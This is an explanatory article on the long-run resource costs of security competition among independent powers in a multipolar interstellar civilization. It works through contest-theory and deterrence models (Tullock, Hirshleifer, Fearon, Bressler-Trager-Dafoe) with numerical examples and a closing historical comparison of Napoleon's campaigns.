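# The resource costs of permanent security competition in a civilization with many powers

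## What are the security costs of a civilization with many powers?

Security competition arises among independent powers when no higher authority can protect them from one another. They arm, watch their neighbours, spread out the assets they most need to keep, and try to reach useful territory first. Scholars of international relations have long studied this behaviour among states. A smaller literature, mostly by philosophers and economists interested in the very long run, covers the same questions for a civilization that has spread to other stars and still has no common government. Such a competition could run for billions of years, so even a modest continuous use of resources would add up to a great deal.

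Much of the thinking about that future assumes that defending in space takes fewer resources than attacking. An attacker has to cross enormous distances and aim using light that left the target years or even millions of years ago. In a discussion of war between galaxies, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research on careers and global problems, concludes that if the defender has the advantage, "violence won't pay and so it probably won't exist", or at least there won't be much of it. If that is right, it is puzzling that anyone would still devote resources to security.

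Conquest is unprofitable only against a power that has already invested in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about cyberattacks on organisations with weak security, treats this as a trivial consequence of any tradeoff between offence and defence, since an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. A galaxy without sensors or shields is easy to take, even if physics would have favoured it had it prepared. The remaining questions are how large the investment in defence has to be and what else comes with it.

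### Singletons, multipolar civilizations and the cost ratio

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom is interested in singletons' shared ability to solve coordination problems that span the whole civilization.

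Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than "world government". A democratic republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be one. Bostrom also includes a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another, provided the code spreads to everyone and directs behaviour closely enough. A treaty that binds every power tightly enough is also a singleton, which matters for any comparison between treaties and governments. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies existed within its reach. Many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

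A multipolar civilization, by contrast, contains several independent powers with no authority above them. They may trade, form alliances and sign agreements, but no one can force them to keep their word.

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilization has developed nearly all the technology that physics allows. Before that point, a power has to guard against weapons that nobody has invented yet and keep up in research. Afterward, both expenses should mostly disappear, leaving only the security spending that results from physics and distrust. Maturity is therefore the clearest case for asking whether security costs are permanent. But it is an assumption, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) that he is unsure whether technology levels off into a state where a civilization can do whatever it wants.

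The offense-defense balance is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of a defender's spending. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann gave an early formal treatment of it as a ratio of costs in 1998. In a defense-dominant world, the ratio is high, so attackers must spend much more than defenders to succeed.

A small example shows what the ratio does. Suppose it is 5 to 1, and a defender's territory is worth 30 units to a would-be conqueror. If the defender spends 6 units on shields, the conqueror needs 30 to break through and merely breaks even. Anything above 6 turns the attack into a loss, and anything below 6 leaves a profit. More generally, if the territory is worth V to the attacker and the ratio is r, the defender has to spend about V/r:

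| Attacker's cost per unit of defence | Defence needed for territory worth 30 | Share of the territory's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1% |

The share shrinks as defence gets cheaper, but it reaches zero at no finite ratio.

This sum leaves out quite a lot. Shields wear out, so the defender has to keep renewing them. A defender who isn't sure of the ratio will want a margin. An attacker moved by hatred or ideology may go ahead at a loss, and then V/r is too little. The ratio also need not stay fixed as budgets grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) on what happens when both sides scale up their investment, and they found that extra spending tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low. (At high levels the effect tends to reverse.)

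Formal models of arming also imply a minimum level of military spending. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their arsenals, but not below a level called the "war constraint", because a rival would then gain by suddenly arming and attacking. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, study a similar two-state choice and find that states do best when defenders have a strong advantage, because the arms burden (the share of resources going to arms and shields) needed to deter attack is then low. They also find that states do worst at an intermediate balance, where deterrence takes heavy arming and the wars that still happen are long and destructive. So we can't conclude much from defence being cheaper than attack unless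 we know how much cheaper it is.

Even a peaceful power has to be ready all the time if it fears beam weapons, because a beam of light arrives together with the first evidence that anyone has fired it. If it feared only slow weapons, it could perhaps wait until a threat appeared before preparing.

The premise that space warfare favours the defender may be false. Carlsmith reports meeting many people who are confident that it's true, but does not share their confidence, though he disclaims expertise in the physics. If they are wrong, everything described below will require more resources.

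### Five kinds of cost

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve: dangerous arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards outcomes that nobody wants. Inequality is mainly about who gets resources, so it is outside the scope of this section. The other three are ways of losing resources. There are two more: frightened powers spend resources on more than arms, and cooperation also uses resources.

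**Arms and shields** are the most familiar of these costs. A galaxy-wide civilization that fears fast projectiles might ring its territory with telescopes to spot them and lasers to push them off course. It would have to keep devoting hardware, energy, and minds to this system even if no projectile ever came. As Bostrom writes, "Arms races are costly even when they do not emanate in war." States at peace already spend money on defense every year.

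**Defensive posture** is harder to see in a budget because it consists of doing ordinary things less efficiently. A star follows a predictable path, so anything built around it is an easy target for a distant enemy. A cautious power might therefore move its people and industry into scattered habitats that change course at random. This would use more fuel, require duplicate factories and slow communication. A signal crosses a computer 1,000 kilometres wide in about 3 milliseconds, but it would take about 8 minutes, roughly 150,000 times as long, if the same machine were spread over the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The delay makes no difference to some work, but for a mind whose parts must constantly exchange information, it could be the largest security cost.

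**Races for unclaimed resources** can happen even where settled worlds can't be conquered, because nobody is defending the unsettled ones yet. If two powers want the same empty star system, each would rather send a slow ship that uses little fuel. But whoever arrives second gets nothing and, if defence is strong, has no hope of taking the system later, so each burns more of its home resources to arrive first. This is known as burning the cosmic commons, after a model by the economist Robin Hanson that Bostrom cites. A strong defensive advantage may well make these races more wasteful, because it makes first possession permanent.

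Every participant would prefer a world with less of these three, which makes them what Carlsmith calls negative-sum dynamics. He is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations could avoid many such dynamics by making credible commitments to each other.

Another kind of cost is **change in the values of the agents who survive**. Suppose that one colony spends a tenth of its income on art, leisure and care for the weak, and its neighbour spends that tenth on growth. If the neighbour's lead compounds, and this happens repeatedly, agents that never cared about such things may end up controlling most of the future. Carlsmith's extreme case is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, would readily sign an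 agreement against that, but a locust has no reason to sign because it wants to burn the galaxy.

It is also unclear how to count such a loss, because the resources are all in use and the agents using them are satisfied. It is a loss only by the standards of someone who values other things, and Carlsmith allows that a locust world might still contain consciousness and considerable variety. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the loss from leaving locusts entirely unchecked at perhaps 20% of the future's expected value, though this is a rough guess and not reliable. The commenter added that serious countermeasures would be needed if space combat does not favour defenders enough.

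**Making and policing agreements** also takes resources. If two powers agree to limit beam weapons, inspectors can't just count weapons, because a peaceful civilization would use much the same large lasers to send power between stars. The inspectors have to monitor the power grid, and each side has to put up with the other's inspectors. A settlement may also leave both sides armed. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries with rival claims to a resource. In the model, peace avoids destruction and permits trade, but arming may be what supports it, and the parties must renegotiate later settlements under the threat of war. A singleton avoids some of these burdens, but Bostrom expects that some types would carry a substantial burden of bureaucracy, and he leaves open whether it would exceed the gains from coordination.

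The five costs partly substitute for one another. A power that disperses its industry needs fewer shields around each piece, and a power that trusts its inspectors can keep fewer lasers. Adding the worst cases together would therefore overstate the total. The net cost is the relevant figure for choosing institutions. It is how much more a multipolar civilization spends or forgoes than the best realistic alternative would.

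### Waste without catastrophe

People who argue for a single authority usually want to prevent a disaster, such as a war that destroys everyone or a weapon that any small group could build. Avoiding waste is a separate reason. A civilization that put a tenth of its resources into defences for as long as the stars last would lose that tenth even if it never fought a war or came close to extinction.

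Catastrophe and waste overlap. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts as an existential risk anything that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that standard, a permanent 90% arms burden would be an existential catastrophe, and a future full of locusts probably would be too. Sorting losses by how they happen is more useful here. Catastrophe, in this narrower sense, is loss through destruction or conquest, and waste is what powers give up through spending, inefficiency or being outgrown while everyone survives. Keeping them separate prevents a common mistake, which is to show that multipolar worlds are wasteful and then argue for a world government as urgently as if the waste were extinction.

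Even a small permanent security burden can waste a great deal. *Astronomical Waste* compares the risk of losing the future with the loss from delaying it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom was not discussing permanent arms burdens, but the same arithmetic applies to them. For such a person, losing 1% of all resources every year forever is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything, and so about as bad as a delay of 10 million years.

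One percent of a civilization's resources can be a large amount in absolute terms. The cosmology paper *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. One percent of that is 2 × 10¹⁹ stars, as many as in a hundred million galaxies the size of the Milky Way. Bostrom assumes that the local supercluster of galaxies alone has 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10 billion biological humans. One percent of the supercluster could then support 10²¹ people at a time, more than a hundred billion times the Earth's present population.

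How much the security burden matters depends on whether value keeps rising in proportion to resources. Bostrom's argument works only if at least a significant part of value does, with each additional happy life counting for about as much as the last. Someone who thinks a single flourishing galaxy achieves nearly everything worth achieving can accept all the numbers and still consider a 10% burden unimportant. So can someone who cares only about people alive now, unless those people will live long enough to use the resources.

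Distance also limits how much of the total can ever be contested. Because the universe is expanding, a traveller leaving today, even at the speed of light, could reach only places that are now within about 16.6 billion light-years, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Expansion will eventually carry everything out of our reach except the small group of galaxies bound to ours by gravity. Powers in different groups will then be unable to threaten one another and can let their outward defences lapse. Rivals within the same group will remain in reach of each other, so they may keep up their defences for as long as they have the energy to do so.

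## Why does competition for resources use up the resources?

Powers within reach of each other have a reason to keep spending on security as long as each has something the others could take. Economists model this spending as a contest, a game in which every player uses up resources competing for a prize, whether or not it wins. Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, proposed the standard version in 1980. A company that hires lobbyists to win a monopoly is in much the same position as a state that buys missiles to win a province. Neither can recover the money, and most of what it buys only offsets what its rivals buy.

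### A prize that already exists

Suppose that n identical rivals want a prize worth V, and that rival i spends xᵢ trying to get it. In Tullock's contest, the chance that i wins is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

This is a contest success function, a formula that turns rivals' efforts into their chances of winning. It also applies if the rivals split the prize in those proportions, provided they are risk-neutral. The exponent r (not the cost ratio that r stood for earlier) measures how decisive extra effort is. If r is 1, making twice the effort of a single opponent gives odds of 2 to 1, but if r is 0.2, the odds are only about 1.15 to 1.

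Each rival chooses its spending to maximize Vpᵢ − xᵢ, so it keeps going until the last unit spent adds exactly one unit of expected winnings. Differentiating pᵢ and then setting everyone's spending to the same amount x gives the condition r(n−1)V/(n²x) = 1. Each rival therefore spends

x = r(n−1)V/n²

and all n of them together spend r(n−1)V/n. Dissipation, the share of the prize used up in the struggle to win it, is r(n−1)/n.

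| Rivals (n) | Decisiveness (r) | Each spends | Dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% of V | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% of V | 90% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5% of V | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8% of V | 18% |

All of this spending is waste for the group, since ten rivals who spent nothing would each have the same one-in-ten chance. But spending nothing isn't an equilibrium, because any one rival could then win the entire prize by spending a tiny amount.

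Adding rivals increases the share of resources wasted, but never above r, which measures how decisive effort is. If r is 0.2, going from ten powers to a billion raises that share from 18% to 20%. So once there are more than a few powers, waste depends much more on r than on the number of powers.

This equilibrium exists only if r is no greater than n/(n−1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. At that limit, the rivals' combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above it, the formula implies that each rival spends more than it expects to win, so any of them would do better by dropping out. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) showed in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* that two rivals instead randomize their spending. Contrary to what earlier writers had guessed, their total spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average, because a rival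 that can always drop out won't accept an expected loss.

Nobody knows what r is for real wars. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), a review of this literature, describes a derivation in which r is lower, and each side gains less from extra arms, when luck plays a larger part in battle. When they wrote it, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions. There is no record of wars between stars to estimate r from, so the figure of 0.2 is only an illustration.

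### Why the waste is usually partial

The formula already includes two reasons for partial dissipation, noise and small numbers of rivals. A third is that the value of a prize may not rise in proportion to its size. Lobbyists seem to spend very little compared with the favours they seek, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues (2020) explain it by diminishing marginal utility. When the stakes are large, an extra slice of the prize adds little for someone who already expects a lot, so contestants hold back. When the stakes are small, the same effect can push spending above the prize's monetary value, and laboratory subjects, who play for small sums, do tend to spend more than the standard equilibrium predicts.

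The stakes between galactic powers would be about as large as possible, but that is reassuring only if the powers have diminishing returns to resources. A power that values its billionth star as much as its first has no reason to hold back, and those are the values that make a permanent 1% loss so serious.

Mistakes can also push waste past 100% of the prize. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) studies rivals who each think their own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. Between two rivals, overconfidence lowers spending because each believes it is ahead. With n > 2 rivals, rising overconfidence increases spending until λ reaches n−1, then reduces it. In Tullock's contest with λ = 1.5 and r = 1, two rivals use up 48% of the prize instead of 50%, but ten rivals use up 122% instead of 90%. The ten together spend more than the prize is worth because each overestimates its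 own chance of winning.

### A prize that the rivals produce

Tullock's contest takes the prize as given. But much of what civilizations could fight over has to be produced, and in those cases arming also shrinks the prize.

In 1988, the economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled continuing conflict between rational, self-interested sides. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines who gets the output. Each adjusts this split until another unit of effort would gain it as much from fighting as from producing. Hirshleifer found that this can settle into a steady state, so permanent hostility is compatible with ordinary economic equilibrium even when everyone is rational.

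In a simple model from Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two identical powers each have resources R, spend G on arms, and turn the rest into output. All the output goes into a common pool, which Tullock's formula divides between them. In equilibrium, each power spends r/(r+1) of its resources on arms, which is half if r is 1 and a sixth if r is 0.2.

A sixth is noticeably more than the 10% that two rivals waste on a fixed prize at the same r. The difference arises because each power bears only part of the cost of its own arms. Had it produced instead, half of the extra output would have gone to its rival. This gets much worse with more rivals. Extending the same calculation to n powers gives an arms burden of

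r(n−1) / (1 + r(n−1))

When everything each power makes is open to seizure by the others, competition among ten powers uses up 90% of their resources if r, the decisiveness of the contest, is 1, and 64% if r is 0.2. With a fixed prize, competition uses up 90% of the prize's value if r is 1, but 18% if r is 0.2. Low decisiveness therefore doesn't protect much when all output can be seized.

That last assumption is very strong, and a defense-dominant civilization would probably not satisfy it. Suppose each power keeps most of its output securely and only a share s goes into the contested pool. (Garfinkel and Syropoulos mention a similar change to their model.) With r = 1, the arms burden then falls to s(n−1)/n. If a tenth of output is contestable, ten powers each spend 9% of their resources on arms, and with r = 0.2 they spend about 2%. How insecure the output is therefore matters at least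 as much as how decisive fighting is. This simple version takes s as given, whereas models with a separate attacker and defender are attempts to explain it.

### Unequal powers

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) found that the poorer side in a conflict often improves its relative position, though one might expect the rich to outspend the poor and absorb them. The poorer side has more reason to fight because its own output is small and it can gain more by taking the rich side's. This result assumes that both sides choose freely between production and conflict.

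For example, suppose that one power has 120 units of resources and another has 80, that they are equally productive, and that r is 1. In the model from *Economics of Conflict*, each puts 50 units, half the average endowment, into arms. This is 42% of the rich power's resources and 63% of the poor one's. They use the rest to produce 100 units of output in total, and each gets 50, so the gap between them disappears. Without conflict, the rich power would have had 70 more units and the poor one 30 more.

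Exact equality depends on the special assumptions that both sides are neutral about risk and that their outputs add together. Without them, the richer power has the better chance of winning. Hirshleifer also found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one when conflict is decisive enough. Still, the tendency toward equality matters in a civilization with powers of many sizes, because a small power can force a larger neighbour to spend heavily on security.

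When two powers differ in productivity, the more productive one can end up with less. If they have equal resources but one is four times as productive, then with r = 1 the productive power builds half as many arms as the other and gets only a third of the pool. It arms less because it gives up more output for each unit of arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps to explain why kings and knights, who specialized in violence, were richer than the people who produced things.

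### Conflict that doesn't last

In the models so far, the powers start with secure resources and fight over output. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, considered rivals who seize and defend the resources themselves, and can use what they win in later fighting. He defined anarchy as a system in which no higher authority regulates this competition, and found that it lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and each contestant has enough income to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy breaks down into a formless state or an organized system such as a hierarchy.

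Decisiveness, r, affects whether a stronger power's lead shrinks or grows. Suppose one power has twice as many resources as another and both spend the same fraction on fighting. If r is 0.5, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.41 after one round of fighting over all the resources, and to 1.19 after another. If r is 1.5, it grows from 2 to 2.83, then to 4.76, then to more than 10, and before long only one power is effectively left.

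This limits which worlds can have permanent security costs. Rivals can go on arming against each other indefinitely if r stays well below 1, but Hirshleifer's model predicts that the competition ends if r rises above 1, quite possibly in a singleton that nobody chose. That prediction depends on treating each power as a single agent. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) instead models groups whose members would each prefer that the others do the fighting. It finds that a mix of fighting and production can then be stable even when r is above 1, though a high r makes the mix easier to disturb. Disunity within the powers can therefore help several of them survive.

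### Can anyone afford to be unarmed?

Tullock's formula has a feature that guarantees some arming. Because it depends on the ratio of efforts, an unarmed power loses everything to an opponent with one rifle. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference matters instead. If two powers have arms G₁ and G₂, the first wins with probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂−G₁)))

where k measures the effectiveness of arms. In the ratio form, 2 tanks against 1 is the same contest as 2,000 against 1,000. In the difference form, it is the same as 1,001 against 1,000. An unarmed power also keeps some chance of holding on, perhaps because an invader gets lost or finds the terrain too difficult. Hirshleifer thought this fitted combat better, partly because pulling slightly ahead of an equal opponent often makes a large difference.

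The change of formula makes complete disarmament possible. Suppose again that two identical powers have resources R each and all output goes into a common pool. If neither has any arms, the first unit of arms raises its owner's chance of winning by k/4. The pool is worth 2R, so the owner's expected winnings rise by kR/2. But that unit of arms also shrinks the pool by one unit, half of which the owner would have expected to receive. Neither power therefore gains by arming if kR is at most 1, which means that a power that spent everything on arms would have at most a 73% chance of beating an unarmed opponent.

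Above that threshold, each power spends a share 1 − 1/(kR) of its resources on arms, which is half when kR is 2 and 90% when kR is 10. In the ratio form, making both powers ten times as rich doesn't change the share they spend on arms. In the difference form, the same increase can take them from spending nothing on arms to spending nearly everything, unless each unit of arms becomes less effective as the powers grow. It isn't clear which form suits a galactic civilization, and the choice between them affects the answer more than most other choices do.

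Stergios Skaperdas established the more general result in 1992. He modeled two agents who have no property rights, meet only once, and produce something together, with each agent's input making the other's more valuable. Even so, he found that neither agent arms if weapons are ineffective enough. They need no treaty or fear of later punishment, because arming would gain them less than the resources it uses up. He also found cases in which only one agent arms and the other keeps producing.

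The difference form gives a much less peaceful result when arms are very effective. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) analyses contests for a fixed prize in which the higher bidder almost always wins. Even if the rivals are identical, some always spend nothing, while at least two sometimes spend close to the second-highest value that any rival puts on the prize. When the top two values are equal, everyone's expected gain is close to zero because the active rivals together spend nearly the prize's full value on average.

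### Bargaining in the shadow of conflict

One possible objection is that these models produce waste only because the players can't negotiate. If two powers both expect that a war would leave each with half the territory, they could split it evenly without fighting. War destroys things and most people dislike risk, so both sides should prefer the settlement.

Rivals would usually rather settle than fight, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas agree that open war is normally a last resort. But rivals that settle still use resources on arms. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-stage game, each side first chooses its arms and then negotiates, and either can refuse a deal and fight. What a side can demand depends on how well it would do in a war, which depends on the arms it has already bought. If the sides divide the output according to their chances of winning, they buy exactly as many arms as they would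 for a war. Settling this way avoids the destruction of war but doesn't reduce the resources used on arms.

The two sides spend less on arms under a different rule, which splits the gains from avoiding war equally. If war would leave only a fraction φ of the output intact, each side spends a share φr/(φr+1) of its resources on arms. With r = 1, this is a third if war would destroy half of the output and 9% if it would destroy nine tenths, compared with half under the other rule. Arms matter less here because the division depends more on an equal split and less on the threat of force. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against making threats could reduce arming even without a higher authority, though they expect that some arms will always remain as a last resort.

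Bargaining can also increase spending on arms. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, drop the assumption that war destroys a fixed fraction of output. In their baseline model with identical rivals, each side buys more arms to guard a settlement than it would to fight. This may be because a side that expects to fight knows its weapons will destroy part of what it hopes to win, while a side that expects to settle doesn't face that loss.

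So the objection is right about war but mostly wrong about arms. To get rid of the arms burden, the powers would have to bargain over the arms themselves and enforce the result, which these models assume they can't do.

### What happens when the contest repeats

Repetition is the usual hope for cooperation without an enforcer. Suppose that the rivals in Tullock's contest, with r = 1, face the same prize every period and agree not to arm. A cheater can take the whole prize once, after which everyone arms forever. Comparing the two streams of income, the agreement holds if each power values the next period at no less than n/(n+1) of the present one. This is two thirds for two powers and about 91% for ten. Patience therefore helps and numbers hurt. (A period here means the time that the others need to notice cheating and respond, which could be very long between distant stars.)

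This calculation assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate. If one victory can remove a rival for good, patience increases arming instead of reducing it. Garfinkel and Syropoulos model this with two countries over two periods. The winner of a first-period war keeps everything that survives and needs no arms in the second period, whereas countries that settle may have to arm again. Countries preparing for war spend half of their combined resources on arms if they care nothing about the second period and have fairly similar endowments. If they value both periods equally and have equal endowments, they spend all their first-period resources on arms, because they are also fighting over the second period.

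A settlement avoids that, but a patient country also has more to gain by breaking it. If both countries value the future as much as the present and trade between them is worth almost nothing, peace is stable for every division of resources only if war would destroy at least about 40% of what they have. Peace is most fragile between equals, because they arm most heavily against each other and would therefore save the most by eliminating their rival. Garfinkel and Syropoulos add that an infinite horizon would make war even more attractive, and cite experiments by McBride and Skaperdas (2014) in which a longer future led to more fighting.

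Trade, however, reduces the share of resources spent on arms. If the two countries' goods are perfect substitutes, there is nothing to gain from trade, and armed peace uses up half of their combined resources every period. As the goods become more different, each country loses more by impoverishing its trading partner, and the arms burden falls. Once it has fallen to a third, peace without any arms also becomes possible, at first only between countries with exactly equal resources, and then between less equal ones as trade becomes more valuable.

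These results depend heavily on the assumption that losing one war removes a power permanently. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that if the winner had to keep spending to suppress the loser, war would pay less and peace would be stable under more conditions. Where conquest is nearly impossible, powers have little hope of ending the arms burden by eliminating a rival, and a long future is more likely to support restraint. The worst case for repetition is when defence is good enough to make armed peace last but a large enough surprise attack could still end it.

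## Does an advantage for defenders lower the bill?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that an advantage for defenders lowers the cost of security competition. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarises the argument that this competition gets fiercer when technology, geography or politics make attacking cheaper and more effective. When they favour the defender instead, a power can make itself safe without matching every weapon its neighbour buys, and the neighbour has less reason to feel threatened and buy more.

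The contests described so far did not distinguish attackers from defenders, since a unit of arms counted the same whoever used it. When the two roles differ, most formal models support Jervis's view that an advantage for defenders lowers spending on arms. The saving ranges from nearly all of that spending to none of it, depending on how much a rival would gain from conquest and whether it cares what conquest costs.

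### Why arming to deter leads to more arming

In Fearon's 2018 model, the source of the war constraint, arms deter attack and also give a state more influence over the disputed issue, even without fighting. Both states would gain by cutting their arms together, since equal arsenals give neither side an advantage in bargaining. But they can only cut as far as the war constraint allows.

The constraint depends on how much the states already spend. A state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy, so peace is worth less to it. It then has more to gain from ending the rivalry by force, so the rival needs more arms to deter it, and those arms make peace worth less to the rival too. Fearon contrasts this feedback loop with the usual security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they can't tell whether their neighbours want territory. His loop can operate without that uncertainty.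 Even shields that threaten nobody would sustain it, because their expense makes peace worth less to the states that build them.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, builds on Fearon's model and makes the loop easy to see. Start with their one-stage version, in which two identical states each have resources of 1 per period and spend a on arms. If they stay at peace, each also gets half of the disputed issues, which are worth γ. If one attacks, it wins with probability p and then receives w per period, while a loser gets nothing ever again. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. Peace is at least as good as attacking if

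(1 − a + γ/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − a) + p·w/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in a gives

δ(1 − a) + γ/2 ≥ p·w

The value of victory is w = γ − c + δ(1 + μ). The winner takes all of the disputed issues, pays the costs of war c, keeps its own resources without having to arm any more, and gains a further μ from the loser's territory. A higher a reduces the left side but does not change w, because arms drain resources for as long as peace lasts, while a victor can stop buying them.

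Made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. If δ = 0.9, γ = 0.2, μ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, then w = 1.25.

| Share of resources each state spends on arms | Left side of the condition | Highest chance of victory at which peace still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 73% |
| 30% | 0.73 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 44% |

An unarmed state in this example would turn down a war that it had a 75% chance of winning. If both states were spending half of their resources on arms, each would accept a war with a 50% chance of winning.

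In the second version of the model, the states choose their arms. To have an even chance of winning, an attacker needs k units of arms for each unit the defender has (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use the inverse of k). An attacker with arms x facing a defender with arms a wins with probability x/(x + ka). With the numbers above, an attacker does best to put everything it has into arms for one period, since it won't need any after winning. All-out attack is worth 12.5/(1 + ka) in total, and peace is worth 11 − 10a. The lowest a that makes these equal is the smallest arms burden that keeps the peace.

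Suppose k is 2. If peace were worth the full 11, a burden of 6.8% would be enough to deter an attack. But once both states spend 6.8%, peace is worth less than 11, so deterrence takes 10.6%. Spending 10.6% lowers the value of peace again, so deterrence takes 12.9%, and the burden keeps rising until it settles at 17.8%. The table compares this with other values of k. Its last column uses a more tempting conquest, in which the winner values the loser's territory as much as its own (μ = 1) and war costs nothing (c = 0).

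| Attacker's arms needed per unit of defence (k) | Burden without the feedback | Burden with the feedback | Burden with the feedback and a more tempting conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 17.8% | no peace |
| 3 | 4.5% | 7.2% | no peace |
| 5 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.8% |

The results here largely support Jervis's claim. Raising the defenders' advantage from 2-to-1 to 10-to-1 cuts the burden by more than 90%, partly because strong defences almost eliminate the feedback. But the gains from conquest matter about as much as the technology. When those gains are large enough, the burden is still 30% at a 5-to-1 advantage, and below about 4.6-to-1 no level of arms can keep the peace.

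More patient states also bear a higher burden, because the gains from eliminating a rival last forever. If the states in the third column cared about the distant future as much as the present, the burden at 10 to 1 would double to about 3%, and at 2 to 1 they could not keep the peace. A civilization that expects to last for billions of years might well be that patient.

All of these figures are minimums, which the states reach only if they also hold back in the competition for bargaining leverage. In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's version, the division of the disputed issues depends on how many arms each side has, not on k. If the states in the example divided the issues by Tullock's formula with r = 1, and neither held back, each would spend 5% of its resources on leverage alone. At k = 100, that is more than thirty times what deterrence requires. Good defences would probably weaken this leverage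 too, since a threat carries less weight when everyone knows that the attack would fail. But neither model specifies how the bargaining works, so we can't use them to determine how much weaker the leverage would be.

### Why an even balance is the worst

In the October 2024 version of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, outcomes are best when defence has a strong advantage, second best when offence does, and worst in between.

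One reason is that arms pay most when neither side has an advantage. In a war, each state adds arms until one more unit costs as much as it brings in through a better chance of winning. If victory is worth φ in total, this happens at

a = φk/(1 + k)²

which peaks at k = 1. With φ = 2, each state puts 50% of its resources into a war between evenly matched attackers and defenders, 37.5% if either side has a 3-to-1 advantage, and about 17% if either has a 10-to-1 advantage. When the terrain or the first move largely decides the outcome, a somewhat bigger army adds little.

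The other reason is that strong offence shortens wars. The third version of the model treats a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability k/(k + 1). A war therefore lasts about 11 operations on average when defenders have a 10-to-1 advantage, 2 when the sides are even, and 1.1 when attackers have that advantage. When the war ends, one side is gone and the survivor can disarm.

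Whether conquest leaves the world better off than an armed peace depends on how much of the loser's wealth survives and how highly the winner values it. In the first numerical example, the victor ends up with 1.25 per period. Two states at peace with k = 2 have about 0.92 each, or 1.85 together, even after spending 17.8% on arms, so conquest is a clear loss. If the winner values the loser's territory fully and war is free, the victor gets 2.0, and then any peace with an arms burden above 10% is worse. Offence's second place therefore depends on assuming that almost nothing is lost when one power absorbs another, and on adding up resources without considering who holds them.

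The model also has a case in which arms are unnecessary. If war costs so much that even certain victory isn't worth having, nobody attacks, whatever the balance. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position. In the first example, it holds if c exceeds 0.55. Strong defence forces an attacker into more operations, each of them costly, but even a very large k would not remove the need for arms, because an unarmed defender would not hold off an invader for 11 operations. The model appears to show otherwise only because its chance of a stalemate doesn't depend on how well armed the defender is. Only costs that an attacker bears even when nobody resists, such as crossing the distance or wrecking the thing it came for, could remove the need for shields.

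### What history shows about the model

Of the wars Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use to illustrate their argument, Napoleon's fit it best. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. The next year, he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. His armies could live off the farmland of central Europe and force a decisive battle quickly, so striking early mattered more than having the largest force. Russia was too big and too poor for this approach. For the 1812 invasion, Napoleon spent half a year assembling 685,000 men, the largest army Europe had yet seen, and lost most of them. The commander and the weapons were much the same in all three wars, which makes the comparison more informative than most, although France also controlled far more of Europe by 1812 and had more men to call on. Napoleon still attacked Russia, so the defender's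 advantage made the war larger but did not prevent it.

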